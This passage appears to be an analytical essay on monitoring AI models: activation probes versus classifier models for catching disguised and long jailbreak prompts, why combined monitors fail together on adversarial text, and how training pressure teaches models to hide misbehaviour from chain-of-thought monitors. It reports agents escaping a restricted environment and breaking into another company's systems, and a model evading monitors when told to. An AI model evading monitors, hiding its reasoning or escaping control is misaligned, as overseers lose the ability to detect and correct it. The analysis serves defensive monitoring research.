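The next table gives results for some of these probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that the researchers prompted to classify the same text. "Disguised attacks" are short prompts in which Gemini 2.5 Pro hid a harmful request. The overall error also covers other tests and gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

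| Monitor | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention probe | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
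| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

Better pooling nearly solved the length problem without compute-intensive training. The rolling attention probe missed 3% of long attacks, while an ordinary attention probe trained on the same kind of data missed 88%. But the rolling probe missed about as many disguised attacks as the simpler probes did, and twice as many as Flash, so a monitor that is robust to long text can apparently still be vulnerable to rewording. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

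They also claim that one variant of the rolling probe outperforms all the language models, but their own results give it an overall error of 2.50%, higher than Flash's. The uncertainty is wide enough that small differences between the best monitors mean little.

The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. To combine them, the researchers set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model, whose answer is final. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either monitor alone. A combined system could also beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers used the test results to identify the best settings.

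Kramár and colleagues left probes on model outputs to future work and did not examine whether a monitor could stop a reply partway through. Long agent transcripts could pose a similar length problem, but that would need to be tested separately.

### Combining unlike inputs

The case for combining a probe with a text classifier rests on their making different mistakes. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of unsafe outputs, and the system flags an output if either monitor does. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they always miss the same outputs, the second monitor is useless and the system still misses 10%. In general, if each monitor misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss

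m² + ρm(1 − m).

The next table adds false positives, assuming that each monitor alone flags 1% of safe outputs and that false positives are as correlated as the misses.

| Correlation ρ | Unsafe outputs missed by both | Safe outputs flagged by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 1.0% |

Independent monitors miss fewer unsafe outputs but nearly double the false positives. In a million outputs with 1,000 unsafe ones, the independent pair would catch 990 instead of 900, but would flag about 19,900 safe outputs instead of 9,990. A fair comparison requires stricter thresholds for the pair, so that together they flag only 1% of safe outputs. Each monitor then misses more than 10% of unsafe outputs, and combining them helps less.

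Giving two monitors different inputs makes their mistakes more likely to be independent, but doesn't guarantee it, because some texts are hard for every monitor. Suppose 20% of unsafe outputs use a disguise that makes each monitor miss 46% of them, while each misses only 1% of the rest. Each monitor then misses 10% overall. If their mistakes were independent across all unsafe outputs, 1% would get past both. But if their mistakes are independent only within each group, 4.2% get past both. If evaders start disguising every unsafe output, that rises to 21%.

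A builder therefore has to measure how often the monitors fail together on text written to defeat the combination. Multiplying their separate miss rates or measuring joint misses on ordinary unsafe text isn't enough, because an attacker who keeps rewriting text until it passes is searching for outputs that both monitors miss.

Cunningham and colleagues found that, on recorded attacks, the probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores had with each other. This suggests that activations supply a different signal, even though the monitors were trained on the same distribution. But the correlation doesn't measure how often both monitors miss the same attack at a fixed threshold, and the recorded attackers were not responding to the new combination. The later human test targeted the complete system and found one vulnerability in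 198,000 attempts, which is better evidence of how the combination performs.

If a second monitor reads only what the first one flags, and the system acts only when both flag an output, independent monitors catch fewer unsafe outputs than identical ones. Two monitors that each catch 90% would together catch 81% if independent and 90% if identical. The usual remedy is to lower the first monitor's threshold. If it then passes on 99% of unsafe outputs, the independent pair catches 89%. Anthropic's system has a low first threshold for this reason, but its text classifier still never sees outputs that evade the probe.

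OpenAI also uses several kinds of input to monitor its own models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, activation probes check for suspicious internal activity, reviewer models read the reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full record of a task. OpenAI tested the system by replaying an incident from July 2026, in which its agents escaped a restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. The replay shows that the system can detect a known failure, but it gives little evidence about whether an attacker could evade all the monitors at once, because the recorded agents could not adapt to them.

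### Training pressure on monitored signals

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, but warns that changes in training may make this signal unreliable. Using the signal as a reward is a particularly direct way to undermine its reliability.

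Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 1,000 tasks and mentions the misbehaviour in its reasoning in 80 of them. A monitor flags only those 80. The developer then lowers the reward for every flagged task and continues training until the flags stop. By then, the model has learned to behave in 40 of the 80 tasks and to misbehave without mentioning it in the other 40.

| | Before training | After training |
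|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour mentioned in the reasoning | 80 | 0 |
| Misbehaviour not mentioned | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

The developer sees flags fall from 80 to zero, but misbehaviour falls only from 100 tasks to 60. The feature had 0.33 bits of mutual information with the label before training and has none afterwards. The reward is the same whether the model stops misbehaving or only stops mentioning it. A probe's score can become uninformative in the same way if it becomes part of the reward.

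One precaution is to hide the reasoning from the automated graders that determine the reward. This removes the direct pressure on the reasoning, though some indirect pressure may remain because the same weights produce the reasoning and the reply. It is also easy to get wrong, and OpenAI discovered that graders had accidentally scored reasoning during parts of its recent models' training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis and assesses the evidence that the mistake did not damage monitoring.

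OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If a monitor depends on a model's reasoning, it would be useful for that documentation to list which fields each grader reads.

Monitoring a model's reasoning became harder with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when the company instructed it to avoid detection. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides messages in text that looks unrelated.

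*Astra is hard to monitor* includes a passage from Astra's system card that describes a decrease in monitorability on OpenAI's standard evaluations as well as on tests that ask for evasion. The Stack quotes the card as reporting that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so shorter outputs alone probably don't explain the drop.

Training pressure may not be the main cause either. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a recurrent depth architecture and that part of its reasoning is not in natural language. A monitor that reads only text would miss that part. OpenAI researchers said the first press report on the architecture had caused undue alarm. A probe could in principle still detect information in activations that the text omits, but a builder would have to test this on the new architecture.

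A drop in monitorability also makes other safety figures harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment, and it may be right. But the number of flags would also halve if both models misbehaved equally often and monitors that relied partly on the models' reasoning caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's.

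To tell these explanations apart, a developer needs a measure that doesn't depend on the weakened signal, such as planted tests with known correct labels. Keeping at least one monitor out of both training and model selection also helps. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags, the choice favours versions that hide misbehaviour as well as versions that avoid it, even though no grader used the monitor's score.
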